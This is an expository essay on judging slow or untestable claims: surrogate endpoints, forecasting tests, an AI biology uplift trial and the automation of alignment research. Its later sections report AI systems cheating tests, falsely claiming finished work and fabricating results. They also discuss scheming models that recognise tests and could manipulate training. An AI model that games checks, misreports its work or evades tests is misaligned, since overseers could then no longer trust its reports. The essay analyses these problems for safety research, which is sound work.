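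In August 2009 CSEP began testing eighteen earthquake forecasts for Italy covering five or ten years, according to *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010). *Evaluation of a decade-long prospective earthquake forecasting experiment in Italy* (Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The best models used more than a century of earthquake records and information about faults. No model adequately reproduced how earthquakes cluster in space. The models' ranking was stable over time, so Iturrieta and colleagues think ten years in Italy can be enough to separate good forecasts from poor ones.

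Tests of earthquake forecasts rely mainly on moderate earthquakes. *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* (2023) used nearly 600 earthquakes, most of them around magnitude 4 or 5. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, so a region that has 600 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in a decade would average about 0.6 of magnitude 7 or more in that time. *Potency-weighted scoring metrics for assessing CSEP Forecasts* (2025) notes that most of the scoring methods give every earthquake about the same weight, although forecasting the few largest matters most in practice. The Californian test shows which model is best at forecasting moderate earthquakes, but we can only assume that the same model is best for large ones. Testing that assumption directly in one region would take centuries.

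### What makes a surrogate endpoint valid

CSEP uses common small earthquakes as a substitute for rare large ones. When an outcome takes years, testers similarly use a surrogate endpoint, such as whether a tumour shrinks instead of how long the patient lives.

A surrogate has to do more than correlate with the later outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion: once you know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment they received should tell you nothing more about their outcome. In symbols, where W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the later outcome:

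P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

For tumours, this means that two patients whose tumours have shrunk equally must have the same chance of survival, whichever drug shrank them. If one drug also damages the heart, its patients will be less likely to survive than patients with the same shrinkage on the other drug, and the criterion fails.

The best-known failure came in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their heart often produces extra beats. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, expecting this to save lives. The researchers gave each patient the drugs, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats decreased to continue with a drug or switch to a placebo. The full results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, appeared in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on a drug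 had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

The drugs improved the surrogate in every patient who entered that comparison, but they more than doubled the death rate. This is probably because they can trigger fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm, especially in a damaged heart. The comparison took under a year on average, so relying on the surrogate had not saved much time.

A surrogate can mislead even when the treatment affects the outcome only through it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose people who make one extra visit a week to a website are 10 percentage points more likely to still be users a year later. Half of that difference might arise because people with more free time both visit more and stay longer.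 A redesign that produces one extra visit a week would then raise retention by only 5 points. If the redesign also annoys people enough to lower retention by 8 points, retention falls by 3 points overall, while the surrogate predicts a rise of 10. Statisticians call such a reversal the *surrogate paradox*.

### Drugs approved on surrogates

The US Food and Drug Administration has used surrogates on a large scale since 1992 through its *accelerated approval* programme, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company normally has to run a further trial to confirm the benefit, so the programme gives an idea of how often a promising surrogate result leads to a benefit that patients would notice.

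In a 2024 study in *JAMA*, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 cancer drug approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug and one use, for more than five years. For 20 of them (43%), a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The regulator nevertheless converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, often because the confirmatory trial showed an improvement in another surrogate, such as the time until the cancer grew. Companies withdrew ten, and seven still had no final decision.

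The other 26 drugs may still have worked. Some trials were unfinished, and a trial can miss a real gain in survival if patients in the control group later receive the drug. But five years after accelerated approval, fewer than half of these drugs had been shown to lengthen or improve patients' lives, so an overseer could not treat the approval itself as proof of either benefit. Surrogates predict patient outcomes more reliably when researchers understand the disease well and have checked the surrogate against many completed trials. The usual example is the amount of HIV in the blood.

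### Combining several early measurements

One early measurement will rarely capture everything a treatment does, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several to predict the late outcome. The method requires two datasets. One comes from an experiment and includes the early measurements and who received the treatment, but not yet the late outcome. The other, usually drawn from older records, includes the early measurements and the late outcome, but needn't include any information about treatment.

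The *surrogate index* is the average late outcome, in the older records, among people with a given set of early measurements S and background characteristics X:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Researchers calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated group's average with the control group's. In the simplest case, this takes only multiplication and addition. Suppose a school programme raises mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If, in older records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

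The estimate is right only if three assumptions hold. The treated and control groups must not differ systematically before treatment, which random assignment ensures. The early measurements must together satisfy Prentice's criterion, so if a school programme also taught persistence, they would have to include a measure of it. The link between the early measurements and the late outcome must be the same in the older records as in the experiment. Athey and colleagues call this *comparability*, and it can fail if, say, a degree is worth less now than when the records began.

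Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian job-training programme for people on welfare. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then tracked them for nine years. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period. Athey and colleagues hid the late Riverside outcomes and tried to estimate this figure from the early ones, using an index built from data on 13,725 people in three other counties.

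| Quarters of data used | Average effect on employment so far (points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Anyone who assumed after six quarters that the early effect would last would have overestimated the programme's benefit by more than 80%. Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find, and much of the advantage faded later. The index allowed for this because, in the other counties too, early employment only partly predicted later employment. Its estimate was within 0.3 points of the correct figure and was available seven and a half years earlier.

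This success has limits for anyone using the method on a new claim. Athey and colleagues knew the nine-year result when they concluded that six quarters were enough. With three quarters, the index would have been a third too low, and no one could have known this from the early data alone. Their check also found that comparability did not quite hold. Among people with the same early record, later employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than elsewhere, a small gap but larger than chance would explain. The precision of the estimate also comes mostly from the assumptions. When they dropped Prentice's criterion and kept the other assumptions, the six-quarter data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

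Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tried the method on nine long trials in development economics. On average it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because some early measurements were missing. They suggest treating such an estimate as a reasonable lower bound. This seems sensible for similar programmes, but a harmful side effect that the surrogates miss would bias the estimate upward.

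Online companies have more experience than anyone with estimating long-term effects from early results, because they run thousands of experiments and care about the users they will have in a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 specialists agreed that early and late effects are usually in the same direction. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The specialists also found that the early value of the outcome itself is often as good a guide as a more elaborate index, though they were mostly judging whether it led to the same decision, not whether it correctly estimated the size of the effect.

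The exceptions, where a short-term measure (a surrogate) fails to predict the long-term outcome, tend to involve quality. Facebook once removed several penalties for low-quality posts, such as clickbait, from what a random group of users saw. After a month, these users were viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Surrogates also become less reliable when people try to raise them directly. If past experiments show that users who are active on day seven tend to stay, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-seven activity rises, but the reason it used to predict retention no longer applies. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that a company can't validate a surrogate without running at least a few.

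The same holds for research claims. A surrogate saves time on later claims because someone waited for the outcomes of earlier claims of the same kind. An automated research system that produces a new kind of claim has no earlier outcomes to draw on.

### Splitting a long prediction into dated steps

If no validated surrogate exists, the team can still predict what should happen before the final outcome. Suppose an agent claims that a tutoring programme for eight-year-olds will raise their earnings at 30. The team could freeze four predictions: higher test scores after one year, scores still higher after four years, more pupils finishing school at 18, and higher earnings at 30.

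As with claims about mechanisms, a step is informative only if success is less likely under a rival explanation. The obvious rival here is that the gains will fade. Higher scores after one year might be 90% likely under the claim and 85% likely under the rival, so they would hardly change the odds between the two. Higher scores after four years might be 80% likely under the claim and 20% likely under the rival, so they would quadruple the odds in the claim's favor. The overseer should spend the money on the four-year measurement, even though the one-year result would arrive sooner and is more likely to be positive.

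Early successes also provide little evidence that the whole prediction will come true if the difficult step comes last. Suppose each of the first three steps has a 90% chance of success, given the one before, and the last has a 20% chance. The chance that all four succeed is 0.9³ × 0.2, or about 15%, and it rises to only 20% after the first three succeed. Asking the team in advance for the probability of the final outcome, given that every earlier step succeeds, makes this clear.

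A failed prediction about an intermediate step is often more useful than a successful one. If the earnings gain can only come through better schooling, and the pupils neither finish school more often nor get better results than the control group, the overseer can drop the claim twelve years early. The team has to say in advance which steps are necessary, so that it can't dismiss a failed step as unnecessary afterwards.

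### How well people forecast decades ahead

An overseer who can't wait for the outcome might instead ask how far to trust the forecast. The contests described earlier provide thousands of scored forecasts made a few months ahead, but there is very little evidence about forecasts made ten or more years ahead.

Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence of how well long-range forecasting works in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He found many old long-range forecasts, but most were too vague to score or gave no probabilities. Studies of their accuracy also seldom compared them with a simple baseline, so even a high share of correct forecasts might only mean that the questions were easy. The review found little evidence either way on whether long-range forecasting can work.

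A 2023 paper by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, and three colleagues provides some of the few usable data. They scored probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers had chosen topics that change slowly, which were the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries and changes to borders. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. On topics where expertise gave no advantage in short-range forecasts, accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened. An overseer may therefore learn something about a field's long-range forecasts by checking whether its experts beat outsiders on short-range ones.

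This is still weak evidence for trusting any particular forecast. It comes from only two rounds of questions, both about world politics. The outcomes are also linked, since one event, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, can decide many questions about borders at once. More data will come slowly, because a 25-year forecast made today can't be scored until the 2050s.

Long-range claims about some physical systems are easier to test. In 2019 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with observed warming. Ten matched, and the number rose to 14 after they adjusted for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences. The physics in the models was better than the modellers' guesses about human behaviour. A long-range claim is easier to judge later if it keeps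 its physical model separate from its assumptions about human behaviour.

### Claims that expire before the test ends

A claim expires when the thing it describes disappears, or changes too much to matter, before the outcome is known. An earthquake model submitted in 2009 was ten years old when the Italian test finished, and seismologists had built newer ones by then. But the earthquakes recorded during such a test can still be used to test newer models. In *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*, Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model on past Californian earthquakes and compared it with 27 models that had made real forecasts between 2007 and 2018. The newer model did better in most periods. Like other backdated tests, this is weaker evidence than a true forecast, but it didn't require waiting another decade.

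Claims about how AI systems affect people go out of date sooner, and researchers can't rerun an experiment on the same people from the same starting point. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used was a kind common in gene therapy.

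Four people with AI help (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished all three core tasks, which was the main endpoint. The trial was too small to show that the models did not help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With a base rate of 6.6%, detecting a doubling would take about 320 people in each group.

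However, when Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, they found that a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step except one. That was the last step in assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and suggested the wrong materials. An overseer who had scored only the intermediate steps would have expected the AI group to finish the tasks more often. It might have done so with more time or more participants, but the trial can't show this.

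When the results appeared in February 2026, the finding that models give beginners little help applied only to older models. OpenAI had released GPT-5 during the trial, and developers have since replaced all the models the participants used. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. A regulator who cited the 5.2% as reassurance today would be making an untested claim.

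Other parts of the study remain more useful. The 6.6% success rate without AI depends on beginners, laboratories and ordinary websites, which change more slowly than models do, so it can still help in planning the next trial. The study also tested the judgement of specialists and superforecasters, who had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it before the results were known. They underestimated how hard the work was, and the large benefit they expected from AI did not appear. The models had been chosen partly for their strong scores on biology benchmarks. Until someone repeats the trial, that is a reason to distrust a new model's benchmark score as a measure of how much it helps a beginner in the laboratory.

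A repeat could be quicker, because the laboratory work took only eight weeks of the nearly eight months between the first session and publication. A team that already has its protocol, ethical approval and analysis code could start soon after a new model appears and give the overseer the result within days of the last session. It could also record a claim about successive models in advance, for example that the advantage over the internet group will grow with each major release, and run a new round for each. The result of any single round would still be out of date within months, but the trend across several rounds would give the overseer some evidence about the next model before anyone has tested it.

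## Claims whose outcomes cannot be observed, or not safely

Some claims cannot be tested even by waiting longer, because their outcomes are impossible to observe or can be observed only by causing the harm that researchers want to prevent. This happens for four main reasons.

**Testing some claims could cause the harm they rule out.** Suppose a developer claims that its new AI system would not seize power even if it had a real chance to. Testing this directly means giving the system that chance, and if the claim is false, the harm may be irreversible.

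**The event happened only once.** A past event may still have left evidence that nobody has examined. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact had caused the extinction of the dinosaurs, because rock from that time contained unusual amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust. If they were right, the same layer should appear around the world, and there should be a huge crater of the same age. Geologists later found both. Claims about what would have happened otherwise are harder to test. If an economist says that a tax cut prevented a recession, there is no evidence from the recession to look for, because it never happened. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that economists often have to fit their theories to existing data because they can't run controlled experiments. The economist could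 record a prediction about the next tax cut in advance, but if it came true, it would support the general theory more than the claim about the first tax cut.

**The prediction or the test changes the behaviour.** A forecast that a bank will fail can frighten its customers into causing the failure. Keeping the forecast secret prevents this, as with the epidemic forecast mentioned earlier, but it is harder to keep a test secret from an AI system that reads everything the tester gives it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a research agent that saves a test for hidden aims in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see the name.

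As in the earlier deception example, passing a test is weak evidence that a model has no hidden aims if a model with such aims would probably recognise the test and behave well. Testers can estimate how often models recognise tests by asking them to tell tests from ordinary tasks, although a model with hidden aims might deliberately do badly at this.

**No measurement can settle the claim.** One example is the claim that it is wrong for an AI system to lie to patients for their own good. A trial could show whether the lies help patients recover, and a survey could show how many people approve, but someone could accept both results and still think the lies are wrong. Carlsmith calls research *conceptual* if experiments and formal proofs are of little help by the time someone has to judge it. This includes speculation about the distant future, even though time will eventually settle it, but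 not Einstein's theory of relativity, whose predictions physicists could test. Carlsmith considers humanity's record on conceptual questions fairly weak. Philosophers, for example, agree more about which arguments are good than about which conclusions are true.

### Why AI alignment has few safe and direct tests

Testers often have to choose between a safe test and a direct one. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) uses drugs as an example. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the result can mislead in the same way as a surrogate endpoint.

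Griffin argues that developers who want AI to be more productive have good options between these extremes. They can train a system to increase the value of a pretend investment account, then a real account, then a whole company. Each stage is riskier than the last and measures more directly what the developer wants, but a failure mostly costs money, and the developer can try again.

The direct test of alignment for a *superintelligence*, meaning an AI far more capable than people, is to release it and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Safer tests exist, but it is unclear how informative they are. Griffin thinks this depends partly on how gradually AI systems improve. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, experience with one should be a fairly good guide to the next, but it would be much less useful after a sudden jump.

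### How passed tests could add up to false confidence

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents help to make their own successors safe. Agents and human researchers study the next model and combine their evidence into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the model is not *scheming*, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, the developer releases the model, which then helps to assess its successor.

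The paper assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argues that the plan could still lead a developer to release a dangerous model by mistake.

The first premise is that researchers cannot safely measure what they care about, so they measure proxies. They might ask a model questions designed to elicit lies, look for signs of deception inside its network, or study a weaker model that they have trained to misbehave. This premise is hard to dispute for catastrophic behaviour, but it does not establish how poor the proxies are.

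The second premise is that people make systematic mistakes when they judge what the proxies show. Bowkis and colleagues use a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. *Crisp tasks*, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria of success, while *fuzzy tasks* lack them, and experts may disagree on the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, people can reliably say whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can fully specify what a bus looks like. Deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about a much more capable model is both fuzzy and hard to check.

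Many tasks that seem crisp contain fuzzy decisions. For example, an agent searching for misbehaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a scenario, and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. An overseer who tries to reserve all fuzzy work for people may therefore find that agents are already doing much of it.

The paper cites the aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves, as evidence that experts can be wrong together. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The example shows that a whole field can be wrong for decades, but it doesn't show how often alignment researchers misjudge their own evidence. The physicists also had an experiment that could correct them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses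 are harder to test.

The third premise is that mistakes in AI-generated research will be harder to notice than human ones. There is good evidence that current systems make mistakes and hide them. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports from April 2026 on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Based on its author's experience, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that systems in ordinary use also oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mostly on large or difficult tasks.

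Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many of these errors easily, but they expect this to change because developers train AI systems to produce work that human reviewers approve of. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes 75 of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 25 remain, and reviewers would miss 20 of them. The reports are much better, but reviewers now miss 80% of the errors instead of 20%. This mechanism is plausible, but it does not show that AI research will contain more errors than human research, and Bowkis and colleagues claim only that it could.

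The closest evidence may be the study by Miao and colleagues, in which human reviewers approved most of the analyses that agents had chosen selectively, though fuller records might have exposed the problem. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes unlike human ones, to produce more work than people can review carefully, and eventually to use arguments that no human can follow. The last prediction is conjecture about future systems.

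Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers, unlike most scientists, can't rely on later work to expose earlier mistakes, because a developer may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument is most convincing for models that could do irreversible damage. With a weaker model, a mistaken assessment would probably lead to misbehaviour that people could detect and learn from.

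### How correlation weakens ten passed tests

The argument's final premise is that the mistakes are correlated. Agents built from the same model share training data and weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. Human reviewers share biases, and studies often share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten might rely on the theory that an AI assistant acts out a humanlike character it learned in training, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten could be unsound.

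Suppose, using invented figures, that an overseer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Each test catches a scheming model 40% of the time and never flags a model that isn't scheming. If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is 0.006/(1 + 0.006), also about 0.6%.

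Now suppose the tests all rely on one assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, no test can catch a scheming model. If it is true, each test catches one 50% of the time, independently of the others. Each test still catches a scheming model 40% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.5). But a scheming model now passes all ten tests about 20% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰), so a model that passes all ten has about a 17% chance of being a scheming one (0.2/(1 + 0.2)).

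| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 18% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 17% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 17% |

The ten correlated tests provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, and another 90 would add almost nothing. Testing the assumption would be much more useful. If new experiments cut the chance that it is false from 20% to 5%, ten passes would leave only about a 5% chance of scheming. An overseer who treated the tests as independent would not know that those experiments were needed, because they would already put the chance of scheming at 0.6%. Every paper could be correct about its own test, and the overseer's only mistake would be in how they combined the results.

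Some evidence suggests that AI systems share errors. In the Science Prediction Universe project, the agents' rankings resembled one another more than they resembled the actual measurements. That project covered laboratory experiments, so we can only guess how strongly errors are correlated in alignment research.

Some shared assumptions are easy to find, for example when two papers use the same technique to look inside a model. Others may become important without warning. A future model might learn to manipulate its own training (*gradient hacking*), which would make every result that had ignored this possibility unreliable at once. The overseer could ask an agent to select a few key papers, which would leave fewer correlations to consider, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

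### Starting with research that experiments can check

Carlsmith also thinks conceptual work is the hardest part of alignment research to evaluate, but he is more hopeful about automating the field. His immediate goal is an AI system that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Such a system should be easier to build and check than a superintelligence, and could then do much of the remaining research.

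His plan begins with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. People have judged such work well in physics and biology. Alignment researchers have further advantages because they can examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour, and can run experiments at computer speed. The Anthropic studies described earlier support this part of the plan. Agents raised measured alignment scores within days, although one of their methods did not clearly improve a production model.

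Next, large numbers of automated researchers would look for better ways to evaluate conceptual work. In one experiment Carlsmith proposes, developers would keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and physicists from other fields would try to reach the same results with the model's help. The results would serve as a blinded holdout for testing whether a method of AI assistance lets people judge work they could not judge alone. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, then see whether people who had missed them could find them with AI help.

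Researchers could also study how models generalise, for example by training a model on easy physics problems and testing whether it also solves medium ones. If it does, that is some evidence about how it will perform on problems too hard for anyone to check.

One objection is that this method does not reveal what the model has learned. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* pointed out that a model could learn to produce either good alignment research or research that looks good to humans. Both lead to the same results on work that humans can judge well, so success there is little evidence of which one the model has learned. The results differ on work that humans cannot judge, which is where the overseer needs to know which one it is. Carlsmith accepts that the method fails if a model is scheming, but the objection applies even to a model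 that is not.

Another reader questioned the division between experimental and conceptual research, citing two measurements of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal, one of about 1 millisecond and the other of about 10. Repeating both experiments would give the same two numbers. To resolve the conflict, someone has to realise that one method may not measure reabsorption at all, perhaps because the signal leaves the gap between cells before they absorb it. Carlsmith replied that coming up with this idea takes conceptual thinking, but that experiments can then test it, so it belongs to normal science on his definition.

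The reader answered that this works only when the AI system mentions the idea. A person can usually check a flaw that the system reports in a paper, but nobody can easily confirm its report that the paper isn't missing anything important. This seems the stronger point, because a safety assessment always depends partly on nobody having overlooked a serious danger. Carlsmith replied that, as long as the system is not deliberately withholding ideas, other sciences face a similar problem, and companies have strong commercial reasons to solve it.

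Bowkis and colleagues raise a related difficulty about training. A developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may learn only to predict their results. Checking whether it has learned more requires a way to evaluate the new tests, which is the original problem. Dividing a hard judgement into smaller ones may help, but some of these will still be fuzzy, and someone has to combine them correctly even though their errors are correlated.

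Carlsmith agrees that combining diverse evidence into a safety assessment is partly conceptual work. He is "cautiously optimistic" that reaching his immediate goal will not require major conceptual advances that experiments cannot check. His view and the opposite one are both judgements, and they differ mainly on how much fuzzy work will remain after the experiments and whether people can do it without relying on AI systems they cannot yet evaluate.

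### The parts that can still become predictions

An untestable claim about alignment usually has testable parts. The table gives hypothetical examples. In each, researchers would commit to the prediction before running the test or training the model.

| Claim | Prediction that a test can settle | Inference that remains |
|---|---|---|
| This training method prevents scheming in superintelligent AI | It removes scheming that researchers have deliberately trained into five current models | It will also work on models that are better at hiding their aims |
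| The next model will not deceive people | It will lie in fewer than 2% of 1,000 disguised office tasks | It will be as honest when lying could gain it real power |
| Auditors would notice a hidden aim | They will identify at least four of the five models with planted aims among 20 models | Aims that arise by accident are as easy to find as planted ones |
| Ten safety tests do not rely on the same assumption | If researchers make one listed assumption false in a small model, at most two of the tests will stop working | There is no other shared assumption that nobody has listed |

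Some of these tests are already practical. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study in which Marks and colleagues tested whether different auditing techniques could detect hidden objectives in language models. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether agents can forecast sets of correlated events where the answer is known, which would show how well the agents handle shared uncertainty. They also propose having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would see only these studies and try to predict the original research's conclusions. A high score would show that the new studies preserve the information in the original research, including any mistakes.

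The inferences in the last column are weakest where current models differ most from future ones. Bowkis and colleagues note that today's misbehaving models are often easy to catch because they write down their intentions while reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. A method that catches these models may miss a model that does neither.

Carlsmith replies that people often draw sound conclusions about situations they have never tested. For example, he can be confident that his acquaintance Bob would not stab him with a butcher's knife, even if he has never handed Bob one. This is a fair answer to the view that only a direct test counts. But confidence in Bob also draws on long experience of how people behave around knives, and nobody has comparable experience of AI systems with a real opportunity to seize power.

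Registering predictions for each new model would provide some of the missing experience. But by the same calculation as for clean audits, ten successes in a row would show with 95% confidence only that such predictions fail less than about 26% of the time. That bound would apply to the eleventh model only if it resembled the first ten, and the first model capable of seizing power would differ from its predecessors in the way that matters most. An overseer should therefore estimate separately how likely the earlier results are to apply to that model, and should not raise that estimate just because earlier models passed more tests.

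## Other checks for claims that cannot be tested in time

An overseer who cannot wait for an outcome, or cannot safely produce one, can still examine the work behind a claim. A *fallback check* is any check that does not require a new outcome, such as rerunning the code or asking an expert. Most fallback checks are much faster than a long trial, and a claim that fails one may not be worth testing in a trial. A claim that passes may still be false, so the overseer needs to know what each check can establish and how often it gives the wrong answer.

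### Rerunning the code and tracing each number

*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, automates the most basic check, which is whether a paper's numbers came from the work it describes. A coding agent lists every numerical result in the paper, reads the paper's code for contradictions, runs it where reading is not enough, and gives each result a verdict. A result counts as *fabricated* if the data, the experiment or the number in the paper differs from what the code contains or produces, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. For example, one paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, but its evaluation script produced that number by adding random noise to 0.85.

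The agent checked 6,978 results from 144 papers written wholly or mainly by AI. It verified half, judged 21.2% to be fabricated and could not settle the rest, often because code was missing. The share judged fabricated ranged from more than half for the 2025 system MLR-Agent to 0.4% for the 2026 system FARS.

When this check flags a fabrication, it is nearly always right. Six AI researchers reviewed the 144 fabrications it flagged in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142. A report of no fabrications is much weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many fabrications the check missed, but they tried a second coding agent on the same 30 papers, and the reviewers confirmed 270 of the fabrications it flagged. If the two agents divided the papers into results in the same way, the first agent missed at least 47% of the fabrications.

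*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from numbers to other kinds of claim. Its *Chain-of-Evidence* standard requires every claim to have a recorded link to evidence that supports it (Meng and Pfister, 2026, *Science One Framework*). Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers that five AI systems had written about five computing problems, such as moving data between cloud servers cheaply. They reran each solution, looked up every reference in scholarly databases, and used language models to compare the method section with the code and to look for solutions that broke the rules of the task, for instance by exploiting the scoring program.

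| System | Scores reproduced | Solutions that broke the rules | References that do not exist | Method sections that match the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
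| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Some of these failures have innocent causes. Meng and colleagues attribute most of the rule-breaking by AI Scientist v2 to a poor fit between the system and the tasks. Other failures look more like selective reporting. In four of the system's seven failed score checks, the score in the paper came from a different version of the program than the one submitted.

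Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne to meet the standard they then judged it by, so its lead is not surprising. The audit also makes mistakes. One of DeepScientist's solutions exploited the scoring program in the same way as a solution flagged elsewhere in the audit, but it did not count as a violation because only two of the five judgements caught it.

A fully traceable paper can still be poor research. All of ScientistOne's scores reproduced, but an automatic reviewer accepted only 6 of its 15 papers. The reviewer most often criticized the five systems' papers for omitting comparisons with published methods and for testing on stand-in measures instead of complete systems. Both vitamin D analyses could also have passed the check, because an honest report of a badly chosen analysis matches its code. The check also needs the code and run records, and Ding and colleagues found that many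 research systems do not release these in full.

### Analysing the same data in other defensible ways

In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams analysed the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, a slight effect in the opposite direction, to 2.93, almost a threefold increase in the odds. One team's report alone would not have shown how much the answer depended on the team.

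Such a study takes months or years to organise, so researchers rarely attempt one. AI agents make it much easier. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* describes 4,946 analyses by four language models of three datasets, including the one on red cards. One of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also audited the full record of each session and rejected a third of the analyses, for reasons such as invented results. The results of the remaining 3,303 analyses still varied widely. For data from an American election survey, even the direction of the effect varied.

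A single reanalysis by an AI agent is worth little, because agents don't seem to converge on the single best analysis, although developers train them to give the best answer. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about trading in a large American share fund and disagreed about as much as human teams had. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that even the same model with the same settings can produce different analyses, and recommends many runs with models from at least two providers.

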